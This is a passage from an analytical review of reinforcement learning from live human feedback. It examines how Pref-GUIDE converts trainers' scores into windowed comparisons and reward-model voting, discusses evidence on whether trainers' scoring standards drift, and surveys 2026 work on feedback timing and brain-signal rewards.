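|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.30 | First is better |
| First and third | 0.35 | First is better |
| Second and third | 0.05 | Tie |

Suppose the agent does the same three things eight minutes later, when the trainer has become stricter and gives everything 0.5 less. The scores are now 0.10, -0.20 and -0.25, but the three results stay the same. A model trained to predict raw scores would predict about 0.35 for the first behavior, between 0.60 and 0.10. Pref-GUIDE instead trains a reward model on the results, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

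Ten minutes of feedback contain about 1,200 samples, and the windows produce about 10,750 different pairs from them. This gives the reward model more examples to learn from, but the pairs contain only information that was already in the scores. They also leave out how far apart the two scores were, so a pair scored 0.60 and 0.30 gives the same result as a pair scored 1 and -1.

The windows also discard slow changes, whatever their cause. Suppose the scores rise steadily from -0.9 to +0.9 over ten minutes because the agent is improving. They rise by only about 0.01 within a window, so every pair is a tie. The method works only if the quality of the agent's behavior varies within a few seconds. It also never directly compares early and late behavior, so the reward model has to relate the two through what it learns about similar situations.

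### Voting by 50 reward models

Comparing nearby scores doesn't help if a trainer scores carelessly. Ji and Chen therefore added a second step, which combines the reward models of all 50 trainers. Each model labels every pair of samples, including pairs from other trainers' sessions. The label is 1 if the model predicts a clearly higher reward for sample A, 0 if it predicts a clearly higher reward for B, and 0.5 if the predicted rewards are close. The average of these labels becomes the pair's new label, and a final reward model learns from the new labels.

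If 32 models rank A higher, 8 rank B higher and 10 rank them equal, the label is (32 + 5) / 50 = 0.74. The Bradley-Terry formula fits this label when A's reward is about 1.05 higher than B's. If 45 models rank A higher and 5 rank B higher, the label is 0.9 and the gap is about 2.2. The reward gap therefore depends on how many models agree, which isn't the same as how much better A is, so a small improvement that every model ranks higher gets a larger gap than a big one that splits the models.

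After the live phase, the agents trained for another 15 minutes on Bowling and 50 minutes on each of the other tasks. Ji and Chen reported separate results for the 15 trainers who had done best on GUIDE's tests:

| Method | Top 15 trainers | All 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one trainer | Better than GUIDE on all three tasks | Slightly worse than GUIDE on the treasure task |
| Voting | Best overall | Best overall |

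In the treasure and chasing tasks, voting also beat a reward that experts had designed by hand, based on exploration and distance to the target. Zhang and colleagues had treated that reward as an upper limit for GUIDE.

The effect of comparing is clearest when each agent learns from one trainer, because GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE then use the same person's scores. Converting those scores into comparisons helped with the top 15 trainers but not reliably with everyone. When Ji and Chen changed parts of the conversion for the top 15, results got worse if the program compared scores from anywhere in the session instead of from about the same time, and also if it counted tiny differences as preferences.

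Comparisons may not have been necessary. Ji and Chen did not test the alternative of subtracting each window's average score from the scores in that window and training a model to predict what remained. This would also cancel slow changes in strictness, while keeping the size of the differences.

Voting also uses more feedback. On the treasure task, GUIDE's model learns from 10 minutes of one person's feedback, while the voting models learn from 500 minutes from 50 people. Ji and Chen did compare voting with a single model trained on everyone's comparisons, so that both used the same feedback. Voting did better on the two harder tasks. On Bowling, they report in the text that the single model did better, but they write in the chart's caption that voting always won.

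Nobody tested the same kind of pooling with raw scores. Averaging the predictions of 50 GUIDE models would also cancel out many individual errors and might have produced much of the same gain. Outperforming the hand-designed reward is therefore good evidence that combining many people's feedback helps, but weak evidence that turning scores into comparisons does.

Ji and Chen also found that voting worked about equally well for the top 15 trainers and for all 50, and concluded that it makes an agent depend less on who trained it. The method itself may partly explain this result. They describe all 50 models voting, and it isn't clear whether they used only 15 for the top group. If all 50 voted in both cases, the agents in both groups were trained on rewards from the same 50 models.

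In Pref-GUIDE's vote count for the treasure task, the models of the 15 trainers with the lowest test scores cast 29.8% of the winning votes, and those of the top 15 cast 29.9%. If the low scorers' feedback had been much less reliable, their models should have cast fewer of the winning votes.

### Do trainers' standards drift?

Ji and Chen found evidence of changing standards by comparing the scores that similar behavior received at different times. They used an image-recognition network to describe each sample in numbers, then plotted the samples so that similar ones were close together. Neighboring points often had very different scores. They also picked eight samples per task from one trainer's sessions and found the closest match to each from at least 100 steps earlier or later. The pairs looked nearly identical, but their scores differed widely.

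This shows that people scored similar-looking behavior inconsistently, but not that their standards moved in any direction. Careless scoring or a poorly chosen delay would produce the same inconsistency. The trainer may also have had good reason to give different scores, because three images show where the agent is but not how long it has been stuck there. Measuring drift would require checking whether scores for matched behavior fell as the session went on, and Ji and Chen report no such test. Performance dropped when they compared scores from across the whole session, which is better evidence of drift because it suggests that scores given close together are easier to compare. But a trainer whose mood or attention varied from minute to minute could also have caused that drop.

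A more direct method is to show people the same thing twice. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) did this with two rounds of ratings of research ideas. An unchanged idea scored 0.44 points higher in the second round, while new ideas from an AI system scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first. Allowing for the drift removed the AI system's apparent progress.

The people in that study had become more generous, and among those who scored Yu and colleagues' robot clips twice, more had become generous than strict. Ji and Chen assumed the opposite about trainers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the two studies, because the research idea and the robot clips stayed the same, while GUIDE's trainers watched an agent learn. The COACH experiment, which used dogs with different histories, is still the best evidence that a learner's past behavior changes the score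 people give its next step. A researcher could separate the effect of time from the effect of the agent's improvement by replaying one recorded clip to the trainer at intervals during a live session, both for an agent that improves and for one that doesn't.

### Live feedback in 2026

Researchers are still looking for ways to get more feedback from people with less effort. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares asking people for "good" or "bad" judgments of a robot at fixed intervals with letting them respond when they choose. The study measures how useful the feedback is to the robot and how much effort it takes to give. Asking at fixed intervals could also reduce the old problem of silence, since it would be clear when a person had been asked for an answer.

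Other researchers want to replace the button with brain signals. Earlier experiments used the electrical signal the brain produces when a person notices an error, which gives a yes-or-no answer. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) uses near-infrared light to track blood flow in the brain, and tries to estimate from it how well an agent is performing. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026), a robot learns from a small set of such recordings, made while people watched without speaking or moving. Such signals might spare people the work of scoring, but the robot's designer would still have to decide whether to treat them as a reward, a label or a sign of improvement.
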